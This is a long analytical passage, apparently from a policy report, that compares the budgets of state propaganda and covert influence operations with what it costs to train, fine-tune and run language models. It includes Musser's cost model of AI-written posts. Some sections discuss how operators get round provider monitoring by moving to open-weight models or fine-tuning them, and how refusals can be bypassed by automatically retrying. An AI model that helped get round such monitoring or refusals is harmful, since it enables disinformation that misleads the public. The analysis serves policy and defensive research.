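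The American armed forces also hire companies for covert persuasion. In 2011 *The Guardian* reported that US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, had awarded the Californian company Ntrepid a $2.76 million contract for software to manage false online identities. Up to 50 operators would control as many as ten identities each, so the software cost at least $5,500 per identity, excluding the cost of writing messages.

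A later network became public when Twitter and Meta removed it in 2022. *Unheard Voice*, a report by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, counted 299,566 tweets by 146 of the accounts over ten years. Most posts got at most a handful of likes or retweets. Meta later linked the network's accounts on its own platforms to people associated with the US military.

In 2024 Reuters revealed that the military had also used at least 300 fake Twitter accounts to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. General Dynamics IT, the contractor on that campaign, later won a $493 million contract to keep providing covert influence services. This is about fourteen times what Project Lakhta proposed to spend in two and a half years. The two sums are not directly comparable, because a contract's full value can cover many years and kinds of work, and the amount spent on writing is not public.

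| Operation | Money | People | Output | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lakhta, 2017 | $12.2 million spent | Hundreds | No total given | Its own accounts, quoted by Holt |
| Social Design Agency | No reliable total | At least 49 in 2026 | 39,899 items claimed, January–April 2024 | Leaked files; sanctions list |
| GoLaxy | Valued at $44.2 million in 2022 | Not known | Not known | Commercial estimate, reported by The Wire China |
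| STOIC, from 2023 | About $2 million allocated | Not known | Hundreds of fake accounts | Officials and documents; the ministry denies it |
| Ntrepid, 2011 | $2.76 million contract | Up to 50 operators | Up to 500 identities | Press report of a contract |
| General Dynamics IT, 2024 | $493 million contract | Not known | Not known | Press report of a contract |
| Zhanggong district, 2013–14 | No payment per post found | Staff of over 200 offices | 43,797 posts | Leaked emails |

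### The Oxford count and what it misses

*Industrialized Disinformation* (2021), by Samantha Bradshaw, Hannah Bailey and Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute, is the best-known attempt to add up such contracts. It surveyed organised social media manipulation in 81 countries and found private firms doing this work for political clients in 48 of them. It also found almost $60 million in payments to such firms since 2009. That total includes payments by political parties as well as governments, though later accounts sometimes report it as at least $60 million paid by states.

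The total averages about $5 million a year worldwide over those years, less than half of what Project Lakhta alone spent in 2017. The researchers could count only payments that had become public, so their total is a minimum. The later contract with General Dynamics IT was worth about eight times that total.

All of these figures come from exposed operations. Those that stayed secret may have been larger, cheaper or better run. Some operators are also trying to leave fewer records, and reporters have learned of two examples from leaked messages. After the first SDA leak in 2024, Sofia Zakharova, the official who appears to oversee the firm's funding, demanded to know why anyone had taken notes at closed meetings. In June 2025, according to Laine and colleagues, staff were discussing how to disconnect the webcams and microphones on the office laptops.

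## What models cost, set against the budgets

A broadcaster's budget is roughly what the government spends on it. A figure for a model's cost is harder to interpret, because the full cost of developing a model can be ten times the cost of its final training run.

### How to price a training run

Training a large model uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks. The basic unit of cost is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. The simplest way to estimate the cost is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they run and the rental price per hour. For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days use 720,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.44 million at $2 each. The rental price covers electricity, the building and the owner's profit as well as the chip.

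Two dollars is still a realistic price. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a paper on biology research by AI agents, calculates its own costs at that price, which it says is close to the 2026 median on-demand rate for the chip.

Many developers do not publish their chip-hours, so outsiders work them out from the size of the model. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word). The cost is then:

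cost = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chip's top speed per second × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and the share of their top speed that they achieve greatly affects what a model costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a top speed of 989 trillion calculations a second per chip, of which developers achieve 15% to 35% during the main training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The same model costs nearly five times as much to train at 15% and $3.00 as at 35% and $1.50.

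When a developer owns its chips, its main costs are the value the chips lose and the electricity they use, rather than rent. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the share of the chips' value that each training run uses up, adds 23% for networking, and then adds the cost of electricity. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and lasts four years. If it is never idle, it loses $1.14 of value an hour. Electricity adds about 13 cents, assuming 1.26 kilowatts per chip with cooling and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of $1.27 is well below the $2 rent. But if the chip is idle half the time, the loss of value per hour of use doubles, and the total rises to $2.41. A state that buys chips for one model and then has little use for them would therefore do better to rent, provided it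 can find a company willing to rent to it.

In a 2024 study from the research institute Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rent were, on average, about twice as high as those based on wear and energy. The gap seems to have narrowed since then. Epoch AI later got $490 million by both methods for Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### DeepSeek-V3

The most quoted price for a model is $5.576 million, for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company used 2,048 H800 chips, a version Nvidia made for the Chinese market, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous use. It calculated the price by multiplying those hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

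The main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took nearly all of that time, 2.664 million chip-hours. Preparing the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000. The last stage, which taught it to follow instructions, took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible, although some people suspected it had hidden a much larger run. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so 14.8 trillion tokens would require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. If the chips achieved 35% of their top speed, the main training would take about 2.6 million chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own scaling formulas and reached a similar total of 2.5 million. It estimated the cost at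 only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour.

Only three to five other laboratories in the world had done this kind of engineering well, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. A less practised team that achieved 15% of top speed would need more than 6 million chip-hours, or about $12 million, for the same main training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments by people who worked on the Singaporean and Swiss national models, also warns that teams underestimate the software that coordinates the chips. Good software for the largest runs is harder for a government to buy than the hardware.

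### What the 5.6 million dollars leaves out

DeepSeek said its figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a small model with one component removed to measure how much that component helps. The figure also excludes salaries, collecting and cleaning text, and running the finished model. It assumes the chips were rented, so it leaves out the cost of buying them. At the $40,000 per chip assumed above, 2,048 chips would cost $82 million.

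heise online's *DeepSeek* therefore describes the sum as probably a small part of the company's total bill. It cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion. That total covers far more machines than DeepSeek used for this model, including those that serve its customers, so it overstates the cost of V3 about as badly as $5.6 million understates it.

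Large training runs also go wrong. During 54 days of training its biggest Llama 3 model, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. More than half came from faults in the chips or their memory. An experienced team loses little each time because it saves its progress often, but a new team may have to repeat days of work.

Until recently, nobody outside the AI companies knew how much they spent on computing beyond the final training runs. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs behind each company's released models and compared it with these totals. They also included an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

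| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, training text written by other models, and models the companies never released. The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12%, which is a lower limit because the total still includes video experiments. Z.ai's total omits the chips it owns, so its share is probably lower than the table shows. Even with generous allowances for error, final runs account for a minority of the spending at all three companies.

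Applying these shares to DeepSeek-V3 gives $25 million to $58 million for research computing. Cottier and colleagues examined four models, including GPT-4, and found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, including their equity. Adding staff at those proportions would bring the full development cost of a model like DeepSeek-V3 to between $35 million and $114 million.

An older Epoch AI estimate, which Lu and colleagues cite, is much lower. It puts the cost of all the computing for a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final training run, or $7 million to $22 million for DeepSeek-V3. The figures differ partly because the older range covers the work behind one model, while the company totals include all of a firm's research, some of it on projects that failed or will only help later models.

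A state that wants a propaganda writer would probably pay closer to the lower range, because it can use methods that DeepSeek and others have published. Denain and Wu expected this kind of copying to raise the share that lagging companies spend on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, seems to fit. But Z.ai also lags behind the leaders, and the share it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence that copying saves a lot of research money is still weak.

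### The largest models and the best free ones

The most expensive training run with a published cost estimate is Grok 4's, from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million and took 246 million chip-hours, about 88 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. The cost estimate could be well off because Epoch AI relied on xAI's own statements, which are often vague.

Grok 4's training run was still the largest known when Epoch AI summarised its findings in September 2026. There may have been larger ones, since leading companies rarely publish the details. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, also puts the record cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of leading runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that growth continued after Grok 4,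 a leading run in mid-2026 cost about $1.2 billion.

The companies' total spending makes a run of that size believable. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that spending goes to answering customers' queries rather than to training.

Strong open-weight models cost far less to train. Lu and colleagues list 25 models, most of them open-weight, but developers reported a dollar figure for the whole final training run for only two. These are DeepSeek-V3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.1, a smaller model that cost about $2.75 million. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours for its open-weight model gpt-oss, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour.

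For other models, the formula above gives a rough cost. If their developers used chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did, the main training for three 2025 models cost about $4.8 million for Moonshot's Kimi K2, $7.1 million for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and $7.6 million for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model. A 2026 model that used 50 billion parameters for each token and learned from 30 trillion tokens would cost about $14 million to train. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the final training run for each of the best open-weight models of 2026 costs in the low tens of millions of dollars, and anyone can download these models for free.

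### The price of adapting a model

In March 2023, Stanford researchers created Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model, with 7 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Generating 52,000 training examples with an OpenAI model cost less than $500, and three hours of training on eight chips cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison by the team, Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model that had written its examples. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) later found that models trained this way copied the stronger model's style much better than its knowledge. That is a serious weakness in an assistant, but less so in software that only has to sound like an annoyed member of the public.

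At $2 per chip-hour, the same 24 chip-hours would cost $48, and newer chips need less time. Larger models are also cheap to adapt if the set of examples is small. Suppose an operator trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 20,000 sample posts of 100 tokens each, going through them three times. The formula gives less than three chip-hours, or about $5. In practice the operator would rent a whole server for an afternoon and spend perhaps $50.

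Bigger changes to a model cost more. If a model writes a language badly, its new owner can continue the main training on a large amount of text in that language, as Singapore's SEA-LION project did for several Southeast Asian languages. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Lu and colleagues give chip-hours for examples of both, which are priced in the table at $2 an hour.

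| What the developer did | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: 52,000 examples, 7-billion-parameter model | 24 | $48, plus the price of the examples |
| DeepSeek-V3: final stage of instruction training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| SEA-LION: 200 billion tokens, 9-billion-parameter model | 1,350 reported, probably nearer 10,800 | $2,700, probably nearer $21,600 |
| SEA-LION: 200 billion tokens, 70-billion-parameter model | 76,160 | $152,000 |
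| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron: reinforcement learning | 140,000 | $280,000 |
| MiniMax-M1: reinforcement learning | 258,048 | $516,000 |

The 1,350 chip-hours reported for the smaller SEA-LION model is almost certainly a mistake. Training 9 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would take about 3,000 chip-hours even if the chips always ran at top speed. The project used eight chips, so the reported figure is probably elapsed time, and the total would be 10,800 chip-hours. The chips would then have averaged 28% of their top speed, which is normal. The same calculation for the larger model gives 31%, which is also normal.

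A government could therefore teach a strong open-weight model to write a neglected language for roughly $150,000 in computing, less than half of what the Social Design Agency planned to spend over six months on a fake institute in Haifa. The training in the table's two most expensive examples, MiniMax-M1 and Llama-Nemotron, was mainly meant to improve reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and programming, which writing political comments hardly requires.

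Computing often costs less than the work of collecting examples, checking results and fixing the software around the model. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot for legal questions, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

### The falling price of running a model

The already low price of generating text keeps falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents per question.

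The rate varies with the test and with time. Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics but only 7 to 10 on games. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7. Earlier estimates vary even more widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found prices falling by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another. None of these tests measures persuasive writing, so a yearly factor of 13 is a poor guide to how quickly propaganda gets cheaper.

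Roodman and Bye measured the falling costs to users, but AI companies that still lose money may be charging less than the service costs them. If investors stopped funding those losses, the price of hosted models could rise. The increase would not affect an operator with a downloaded model, since it pays for its own chips.

The further fall in prices hardly matters for most influence operations. It reduces the cost of drafting the Social Design Agency's target of 60,000 comments a month from about $150 at 2023 prices to $12. The saving is larger for an operator that wants software to do more than write, for instance to read thousands of local news stories and choose which to exploit. The biology project mentioned above passed 75 billion tokens through DeepSeek's hosted models in a month, for about $3,300 at list prices. All but 1.4 billion of those tokens were repeated material, which DeepSeek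 bills at a much lower rate.

The 13-fold figure applies only to using models. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper, but more slowly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months. At that rate it falls eightfold in two years, which would bring the final training run for a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 down to about $700,000 by the end of 2026. The estimate is based on earlier models, though, and the pace may have changed since.

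### The comparison

The table compares the main budgets and covert operations from the two previous sections with three prices: $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's final run, ten times that ($56 million) for the full development of such a model, and $490 million for Grok 4's final run. The $56 million is in the middle of the range for full development. Each result is the price divided by the daily spending, which gives a number of days. For RT's parent company, 32.08 billion roubles a year at 83.25 to the dollar is $385 million, or $1.06 million a day, so $5.6 million equals about 5.3 days of spending.

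| Budget | Per year | Per day | $5.6 million | $56 million | $490 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, foreign propaganda, about 2015 | About $10 billion | $27.4 million | 5 hours | 2 days | 18 days |
| Russia, all state media, 2026 | $1.76 billion | $4.8 million | 1.2 days | 12 days | 102 days |
| US Agency for Global Media, fiscal 2026 | About $650 million | $1.8 million | 3 days | 31 days | 9 months |
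| RT's parent company, 2026 | $385 million | $1.06 million | 5 days | 53 days | 1.3 years |
| Foreign Office grant to the BBC World Service, 2025–26 | About $180 million | $493,000 | 11 days | 114 days | 2.7 years |
| Project Lakhta, 2017 | $12.2 million | $33,400 | 5.5 months | 4.6 years | 40 years |
| Russia, promoting content online, 2026 | $8.8 million | $24,100 | 7.6 months | 6.4 years | 56 years |

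The exchange rate makes little difference. The Russian draft budget assumed 92.2 roubles to the dollar, and at that rate the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run equals 5.9 days of RT's budget instead of 5.3. The comparison with the troll farm depends more on which of its figures one uses. The Internet Research Agency was asking for about $1.25 million a month in September 2016, so the run's $5.6 million cost would cover four and a half months. The whole of Project Lakhta actually spent about $1 million a month that year, and at that level the same sum would cover more than five and a half months.

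DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost less than two weeks' budget for every broadcaster in the table. It would be a major expense for the covert operations, and full development would take several years of their budgets. Grok 4's final run cost more than RT receives in a year, but it would be a modest expense for the Chinese state if the old $10 billion figure is roughly right.

All of them could afford to adapt an existing model. The $152,000 for the larger SEA-LION model equals about three and a half hours of RT's budget and less than five days of Project Lakhta's. Even STOIC, the Israeli firm with a contract worth about $2 million, could have paid for it with 8% of that money.

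### Reading the ratios

Describing a model's training cost as "five days of RT" compares a single purchase with a yearly expense. RT needs another $385 million the next year, but a trained model can still be used. If a government used a $5.6 million model for three years, training would cost about $1.9 million a year, or about 0.5 per cent of RT's budget. The government would also have to pay to run the model. Renting an eight-chip server, which could run a model of DeepSeek-V3's size if each chip had enough memory, costs about $140,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour.

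Models go out of date. Lu and colleagues note that the big commercial providers replace theirs after a few months to a year, and advise governments to plan for regular upgrades. A state that wanted to keep up would have to pay for training repeatedly, so the cost would become more like a yearly budget. Having an outdated model matters less for propaganda than for most uses, because an operator can paste the day's news into an old model's instructions and get a current article.

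The ratios also use a broadcaster's whole budget, but RT needs that money for broadcasting. A better comparison is the roughly $48 million that Russia added for state media in November 2026. It would pay for DeepSeek-V3's final run eight times over, but would not cover the $56 million for full development. Even so, a government could spread that cost over several years.

The largest distortion comes from comparing a full budget with only part of a model's cost. RT's $385 million includes its managers, failed programmes and electricity, while DeepSeek's $5.6 million includes only the computing for one successful training run. Using the full development range of $35 million to $114 million, DeepSeek's cost rises from about five days of RT's budget to roughly one to three and a half months of it. Grok 4's $490 million also covers only the final training run, and a state that wanted to compete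 with the leading companies would have to match their research too. OpenAI spent about 13 times RT's annual budget on research computing in 2024.

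## Economic models of renting, adapting or building

Even if a government can afford a language model, whether the model saves it money depends on how many posts the government wants, what its writers earn and how good the free models already are. In 2023 Musser used these factors in equations for short social media posts, covering only the cost of producing the text. He compared paying people to write everything with paying them to check drafts from a hosted model, a downloaded model or a model the propagandist has trained.

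### From an hour's pay to the price of a post

A hand-written post costs the writer's hourly pay divided by the number of posts written in an hour. In the middle of Musser's ranges, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts, so each one costs 36 cents.

With a model, the same person checks drafts instead, which Musser assumes is between two and ten times as fast as writing. At six times the speed, the person checks 90 drafts an hour, at 6.1 cents each. Generating each draft adds about 1 cent. The operator also pays for unusable drafts, so if three quarters are usable, each finished post takes 1.33 drafts and costs 9.4 cents, about a quarter of the cost of a hand-written post.

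In general, checking is cheaper than writing when:

(pay ÷ (speed-up × posts per hour) + generation cost) ÷ usable-output rate < pay ÷ posts per hour

Generation costs so little that the speed-up only has to slightly exceed the number of drafts needed for one usable post. Goldstein and colleagues had published this rule of thumb earlier the same year.

The usable-output rate depends on the checker as well as the model. A checker who spends longer repairing drafts can use a larger share of them, but checks fewer per hour.

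### Where the numbers come from

The pay figures come from press reports on Russian troll farms. BuzzFeed News found job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 that offered 40,000 roubles a month at the Internet Research Agency. Musser converts this to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The range is wide because the rouble collapsed in late 2014 and the working month could have been 160 to 240 hours. An older BuzzFeed article about the agency's budget implies $3.62 to $5.44 an hour. In 2022 a reporter from the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* got a job offer from Cyber Front Z that worked out at $1.41 to $2.78 an hour.

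According to the same reports, Cyber Front Z had a quota of 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the agency's Twitter staff in 2014 had to write five or six an hour.

Musser's calculation samples pay and writing speed independently, so it can combine the highest wage with the slowest writer. In the reports, though, the lower-paid writers had the higher quota. A Cyber Front Z comment cost between 6 and 14 cents, while a tweet from the older operation cost between about 58 cents and $1.09. These are almost different products, since a comment under someone else's post takes less thought than keeping up a false American identity. Over 10 million posts, a model that is usable 75% of the time would save about $600,000 at the midpoint of Cyber Front Z's figures, compared with $2.7 million at the midpoint of Musser's full ranges.

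The evidence on checking speed is even weaker, because nobody had timed troll farm employees checking comments and the figures come from programmers who use software that suggests code. One study implies that the programmers checked suggestions at least 2.27 times as fast as they wrote code, and another implies 4.26 times.

### When renting, fine-tuning and building pay

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values because the ranges were wide. On average, a model breaks even when 25% of its drafts are usable, and 95% of the results fell between 12% and 51%. Using only the midpoint of each range gives 19%. The average is higher because it includes cases where people check drafts slowly, which require a much larger share of usable drafts to break even.

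If 75% of a model's output is usable, the average saving over 10 million posts is $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few governments post that much. Musser estimated from file sizes that Twitter's public releases covering parts of October 2018 to December 2021 contained about 5 million posts from Russian operations. A model would have saved about $1.5 million on those posts, or roughly $500,000 a year, equal to half a day of RT's budget. Russia's real output was certainly larger, because Twitter's releases had long gaps and covered only one platform.

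Fine-tuning pays off quickly. Suppose an operator can spend $600 fine-tuning an open-weight model so that 85% of its drafts are usable, or use an equally good hosted model whose owner notices one misuse in every thousand drafts. The fine-tuned model becomes cheaper after about 130,000 posts, though estimates range from 38,000 to 420,000.

Building a model takes far longer to pay off. Musser used $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 originally cost to train, and assumed that the new model would be usable every time. At the midpoints, the comparison with the $600 fine-tune goes as follows:

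- Generating and checking one draft costs 7.08 cents with either model.
- The fine-tuned model is usable 85% of the time, so a finished post costs 7.08 ÷ 0.85 = 8.33 cents.
- The custom model wastes no drafts, so a finished post costs 7.08 cents, a saving of 1.25 cents.
- Building costs $4,599,400 more than fine-tuning. Dividing that by the unrounded saving of $0.01249 gives about 368 million posts.

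Musser's average over all the combinations is 410 million, with a range of 82 million to 1.1 billion. Even 368 million is more than four times the total of about 81 million for the ten countries that Musser lists from Twitter's releases. Of the operations described so far, only China's, with an estimated 448 million comments a year, is on that scale. Many separate government offices write those comments, so no single office would earn back the price of a model.

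The calculation also assumes that free models will not improve. If someone releases an equally good open-weight model before the state has posted its 368 million comments, the saving stops and the state never recovers the rest of what it spent.

### What monitoring costs an operator

Musser assumes that when the owner of a hosted model closes an operator's account, an employee needs between half an hour and two hours to replace it, which costs $6.84 on average. Generating a draft risks detection even if the operator discards it, so operators who use a less reliable model are caught more often per finished post.

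An operator whose only alternative is writing by hand will tolerate many closed accounts. At the midpoints, a hosted model that is usable 75% of the time saves 27 cents per post, or 20 cents per draft. Closed accounts cancel that saving once more than about one in 34 drafts leads to a closure, a detection rate of 3%. Musser's average is 4%, with a range of 0.9% to 12%. At 4%, a campaign of 10 million posts would lose more than half a million accounts. Detection rates below 0.1% have hardly any effect.

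The result is very different if the open-weight model is only slightly worse than the hosted one. Suppose 75% of the hosted model's drafts are usable, compared with 70% of the free model's. A finished post then costs 9.44 cents with the hosted model and 10.11 cents with the free one, so the operator will switch to the free model once lost accounts cost it more than about two thirds of a cent per post. This happens at a detection rate of 0.07%, or one closed account in about 1,350 drafts. Once the operator has switched, better monitoring of the hosted model doesn't raise its costs any further.

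Monitoring can cost this operator at most about $67,000 over 10 million posts. Musser gives a much higher average for the same case, $740,000, with a range of $44,000 to $3 million. That figure does not follow from the paper's own inequality, which gives about $96,000 when averaged over all the ranges. Elsewhere the paper puts the cost at under $250,000 for a free model that is 90% as good as the hosted one, which does fit the inequality. Correcting the error strengthens Musser's argument, because the smaller sum makes monitoring look even weaker.

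Monitoring is worth more where open-weight models are poor. If the best open-weight model wrote usable posts in some language only 30% of the time, giving up the hosted model would cost the operator $1.4 million over 10 million posts. The hosted model's owner could also make each closed account more expensive to replace, for example by requiring proof of identity. In the equations, doubling the replacement cost has the same effect as doubling the detection rate.

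Musser also allows for operators who might give up on models altogether after losing an account, even though a free model would save them money. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the work, suggests in a plain-language summary that a detection rate of about 1% could be enough to push propagandists towards open-weight models. A rate of 10% would wipe out the whole $3 million saving, but CSET calls that extremely hard to achieve.

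### The sum at 2026 prices

The price of generating text has changed most since 2023. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard machine-written misinformation is to check, found that cheap models such as Qwen3.5-Flash wrote an article for about 0.1 cents. A short post costs less, so 0.1 cents is a cautious estimate for one draft.

Pay seems to have changed less. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of persuasion by language models, cites a NewsGuard report that Russian troll farm workers earn $660 a month for 100 comments a day. That is 22 cents a comment if they work every day and 30 cents if they work five days a week, not far below Musser's midpoint of 36 cents. The table's 2026 estimates therefore keep the 2023 pay and speeds, but use 0.1 cents per draft, $50 for fine-tuning and $5.6 million for training, the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final run.

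| Question | Musser's average (95% range) | Midpoints, 2023 prices | Midpoints, 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable-output rate at which a model breaks even | 25% (12% to 51%) | 19% | 17% |
| Saving over 10 million posts, 75% usable | $3 million ($430,000 to $9.4 million) | $2.7 million | $2.8 million |
| Detection rate that deters an operator with no other model | 4% (0.9% to 12%) | 3.0% | 3.1% |
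| Most that monitoring can cost over 10 million posts, with a 70% usable free model | $740,000 ($44,000 to $3 million) | $67,000 | $59,000 |
| Posts before a fine-tuned model beats an equally good hosted one | 130,000 (38,000 to 420,000) | 75,000 | 6,200 |
| Posts before building beats fine-tuning | 410 million (82 million to 1.1 billion) | 368 million | 514 million |

Cheaper computing barely changes most of the conclusions, because it doesn't reduce the cost of checking, which already made up 6.1 of the 7.1 cents that each draft cost.

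Fine-tuning now pays for itself almost immediately. At the Social Design Agency's target of 2,000 comments a day in France and Germany, it would take just over three days to post the 6,200 comments needed to break even. Even teaching a large model a neglected language, which might cost $152,000, would pay for itself after about 520,000 posts, compared with writing them by hand.

The operator also needs hardware to run the model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) simulated the computing needs of several past campaigns, including one of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit. Ten old data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle any of them. At Musser's midpoint, people would charge $18,000 to $36,000 to write the Brexit posts, so the hardware could pay for itself in one campaign. The simulation covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters,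 and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small write well enough.

Building a model has become harder to justify. Wasted drafts cost less than they did, so a perfect model now saves only 1.09 cents per post. The $5.6 million figure also understates the cost of building, because it covers only the final training run of a model that anyone has been able to download since 2024. A state would have to spend more to beat the free models of 2026. At $56 million, the estimate for full development, it would recover its costs only after 5.1 billion posts, or more than 11 years of China's estimated output.

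The result depends even more on the gap in usable output between the two models. If 95% of the fine-tuned free model's drafts were usable instead of 85%, the $5.6 million model would need 1.7 billion posts to pay for itself. Automatic checking would also weaken the case for building a model. If software screened the drafts for another 0.1 cents each and a person read only one in ten, a fine-tuned model could produce 10 million posts for about $95,000, and the $5.6 million model would need 3.9 billion posts to break even.

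Building looks much better if the state could trust its own model to post unchecked, while a person still had to read every draft from the free one. The state would then break even at about 78 million posts, which a very large operation could reach. Musser's lower figure for an unchecked model, 10.7 million, comes from comparing it with writing by hand rather than with the cheap fine-tune. Such a wide gap in reliability seems unlikely when the free models are already good. An operator willing to publish unchecked text could also publish the free model's drafts and accept some bad ones.

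### Estimates that leave out the checker

Several later studies report far larger savings than Musser, mainly because they leave out the cost of having a person check the drafts. *Tailored Truths* puts the cost of a machine-run debate at under half a cent and treats a debate as equal to three comments. It concludes that the machine is 147 times as cost-effective as the Russian workers. With the cost of checking included, Musser's midpoint estimates give a factor of about four.

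*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) makes a similar comparison for news articles. A Chinese content seller charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten a day would cost $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini could write the same 300 articles for 30 cents, and a rented machine running Meta's open-weight Llama 3 could do it for $9. If an editor on Musser's midpoint pay spent ten minutes on each article, the monthly bill would rise to about $274, nearly all of it wages, which is still 94% less than the seller's price.

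The same study found that only three of the 13 models it tested refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category. Refusals also matter less than bad drafts, because software can recognise a refusal and try again without anyone reading it.

Skipping human review makes sense for some uses. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) studied fraudulent emails tailored to their targets and valued each success at $136. Fully automated emails earned more per hour than those a person spent a minute on. An hourly measure favours whichever method takes the fewest hours, but full automation still makes sense for a criminal, who loses little when one email fails. A propagandist has more reason to pay for review, because a clumsy post can expose a whole network of accounts.

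### Accounts and audiences

Musser's model estimates the cost of a post but not of the account that publishes it. Most platforms confirm a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and dealers sell access to throwaway numbers. The University of Cambridge's Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms and puts a typical verification at around 50 cents. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports prices from as little as 8 cents, and The Jerusalem Post gives a typical price of under 30 cents.

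The sooner a platform removes an account, the more the account's price adds to the cost of each post. A 30-cent account that publishes 100 posts adds 0.3 cents to each. If the platform removes it after two posts, it adds 15 cents to each, nearly twice the price of a checked machine-written post. In a 2024 test by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, X removed half of the fake accounts that the researchers had identified, and most platforms struggled to remove the fake accounts on their sites.

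A believable identity costs much more than a phone number. Ntrepid's 2011 contract with the US military came to at least $5,500 per identity. At that price, an identity would have to publish more than 19,000 posts before the savings from writing them with a language model equaled the identity's cost.

At the cheap end of the market, an operator may not need writers. According to figures from the same NATO centre, quoted by the index, €10 buys 200 comments. That is 5 euro cents each, including the account that posts the comment, which is less than the 8 cents that a checked machine draft costs at Musser's midpoints and 2026 prices. Such comments are probably generic, but they would be enough to make a post look popular.

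Getting people's attention costs far more than generating the text. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements to recruit people to talk about politics with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for the model, or a little over 1% of the total. If these conversations were as persuasive as those in the paper's surveys, each additional supporter cost $74. Two methods that paid people to take part lowered this to $53 and $48, compared with $100 for video advertising.

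The comparison with video depends on unequal assumptions about how much of each effect would survive in real life. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect, but that a video would keep only 1% of its effect in a survey, the lowest estimate from the experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of video to about $7 per supporter and make it far cheaper than the chatbot.

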